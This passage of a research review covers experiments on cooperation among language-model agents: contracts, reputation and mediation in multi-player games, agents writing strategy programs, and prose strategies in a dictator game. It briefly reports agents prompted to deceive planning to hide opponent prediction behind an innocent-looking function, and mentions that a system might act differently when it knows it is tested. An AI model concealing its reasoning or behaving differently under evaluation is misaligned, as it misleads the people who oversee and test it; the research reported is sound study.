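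Contracts were the only mechanism that worked about as well with three players as with two. In the three-player game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting for every player, whatever the others did. An agent under such a contract doesn't have to predict what the others will do.

Average payoffs under contracts were high, but some were split very unequally between players. Claude averaged 1.69 in the three-player game, although an agent could secure at least 2 by rejecting every contract and defecting. Qwen averaged 3.55, more than each player gets under full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between repetitions, but they fit Tewolde and colleagues' remark that Claude was sometimes "overly nice". A contract can transfer payoffs between players as well as reward cooperation, so an agent that signs carelessly can end up worse off than if nobody had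 cooperated.

### Why changing partners made cooperation harder

In the three-player game, the agents achieved 33% of the possible gain when they kept the same partners, but only 10% to 17% when their partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues don't claim to know why, but they suggest that free riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few uncooperative agents can spoil everybody's interactions.

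The agents' behaviour gives this some support. In the first round with reputation, when nobody had a record yet, all models except Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the three-player game. Later partners saw those defections in the agents' records. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the last round. Surprisingly, they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations but never mentioned reciprocity.

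A record of defections also doesn't show whether an agent was exploiting its partners or punishing them. The fuller version was meant to solve this by showing whom a partner had been playing with. But agents did worse with it in every game except the baseline test, a simpler coordination game, where the difference was small. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, their share of the possible gain rose from 36% to 54% when the fuller version covered two rounds instead of three, so they may simply have handled long records badly.

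Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation can support cooperation with credible threats if agents see the complete history. The agents in the experiment saw only three rounds, and the proof doesn't establish that threats are credible in that case.

### What selection for payoff changed

People who use AI agents will probably switch to the ones that earn more. To model this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that did better than average against the current mixture. After 1,000 steps, the average payoff in the three-player game rose to almost 3 under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, the same process eliminated the little cooperation there had been. They couldn't do the calculation for reputation, where an agent's payoff depends on a changing series of partners.

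The reason is clearest with mediation. In the initial mixture, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 2.66 each, compared with 2.31 for Qwen and 2.12 for GPT-4o. As the models that often failed to delegate became rarer, the others met each other more often and earned more. Under repetition, Claude and Gemini earned almost 3 against the final population, while Qwen would have earned only 2.47.

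This is encouraging, but the process only chose among six existing models. Nobody could introduce a new agent designed to exploit the cooperators, the way defectors exploited cooperators in LaVictoire's population. Tewolde and colleagues also chose games in which cooperation makes everybody better off than mutual defection. Their theorem covers only outcomes that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, so it does not cover full cooperation in the transfer game.

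### Programs that language models write

CoopEval did not include program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can read strategies written as code, then whether they can write such strategies.

Their reading test, SPARC, consists of 239 programs written by people for the repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. For each program, the model has to predict whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string only reduced this to 84%, so the model wasn't just recognising well-known strategies by their names. Other models needed to reason step by step. Asking Mistral Small to do so, for example, raised its accuracy from 40% to 80%. All models were less accurate on programs that randomise.

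These scores are good, but the question does not distinguish tit for tat from a program that always cooperates. The correct answer is yes for both, although only tit for tat punishes a defector. An agent needs to make this distinction to decide whether it can safely defect.

In the writing test, two Kimi K2 agents each wrote a program to play ten rounds against the other's program. Each program could read the other's current source code. The agents then saw the results and the code, and rewrote their programs, ten times in all. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, which lowers the other player's score.

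The agents' instructions clearly affected the programs they wrote. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses more often than other agents, and only they used feints regularly. One deceptive agent planned to calculate its opponent's next move and hide the calculation behind a function that looked like a simple rule. The program it submitted had no decoy, but it still predicted the opponent's reply to each possible move and picked the move with the best result.

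Deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. All three types scored highest against cooperative agents, though the other two types exploited them only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let the more successful types become more common, the score-maximisers came to dominate the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

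The programs read each other's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and mostly turned into versions of tit for tat. They could do this because each match had ten rounds, so a program could respond to its opponent's earlier moves instead of its opponent's code. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether language models could sustain cooperation in a game played only once, where programs can respond only to each other's source code.

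A smaller experiment came closer to the original idea of a program equilibrium. Pairs of agents using DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, not only exact copies. In ten matches of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so some of this cooperation may not have depended on similarity.

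None of these tests had more than two players. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest adding more players in future work to see whether two agents would team up against a third.

### Strategies in plain words

Glass argues that if a program needs a language model to interpret its opponent's code, the players might as well publish their strategies in prose. In his game, a dictator has 60 units and can either share them equally with another player or keep them all. The dictator sees the other player's strategy before deciding. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played each other in every possible pairing and in both roles.

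The payoffs are logarithmic, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. As a result, a recipient gains about five times as much from a share as the dictator loses by giving it, so conditional cooperation requires little sacrifice. Mirror, a strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it, had the highest score, 59.1. The two lowest scores were 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

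When Mirror meets another copy of Mirror, both sharing and both taking fit its rule. Claude, the language model acting as judge, chose sharing because it considered the strategy cooperative in spirit. A proof using Löb's theorem settles the same question for FairBot, but for Mirror the answer depends on how the judge interprets the text. Two other models agreed with Claude in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, and all the disagreements were about how to classify strategies by their treatment of others.

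Two of the nine strategies judge a player by how it treats third parties. Cooperation coalition shares with cooperative players. Like the strict programs described earlier, it doesn't share with defectors, and it also doesn't share with anyone who shares with them. Chivalry protects generous players by treating each player the way that player would treat someone who always shares.

| Dictator | To Mirror | To Cooperation coalition | To Chivalry | To one who always shares | To one who always takes |
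|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares | Shares | Shares | Shares | Takes |
| Cooperation coalition | Shares | Shares | Takes | Takes | Takes |
| Chivalry | Shares | Takes | Shares | Shares | Takes |

Each rule addresses a weakness of simple reciprocity. Cooperation coalition keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading when there are no defectors, by making their generosity unprofitable. Chivalry makes it unprofitable to exploit generous players. A dictator gains about 0.7 by taking from a generous player but loses 3.4 for every Chivalry player, who refuses to share with it in return. Exploitation is therefore profitable only if generous players outnumber Chivalry players by more than five to one.

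Glass simulated how the mixture of strategies would change if those with higher payoffs became more common. From 80% of random starting points, the mixture settled on equal proportions of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a simple conditional cooperator, and unconditional cooperators almost disappeared. From the other 20%, Chivalry survived, as did the unconditional cooperators it protected. This second outcome is stable only if receiving a share is worth more than four times what the giver loses by giving it. With these payoffs, the dictator must have more than about 26 units to divide.

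The results depend on which nine strategies Glass included. The players' documents always describe exactly what the players will do, but he acknowledges that a real AI system might behave differently when it knows someone is testing it. Each encounter also involves only two players, so a dictator can punish one player without hurting a bystander, which isn't possible in the three-player prisoner's dilemma.

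Even so, the two rules punish each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry for helping players who support defectors, and Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition for exploiting generous players. When they meet in both roles, they get about 40% less in total than if they had shared, although the outcomes they promote differ in overall welfare by only 0.3%.
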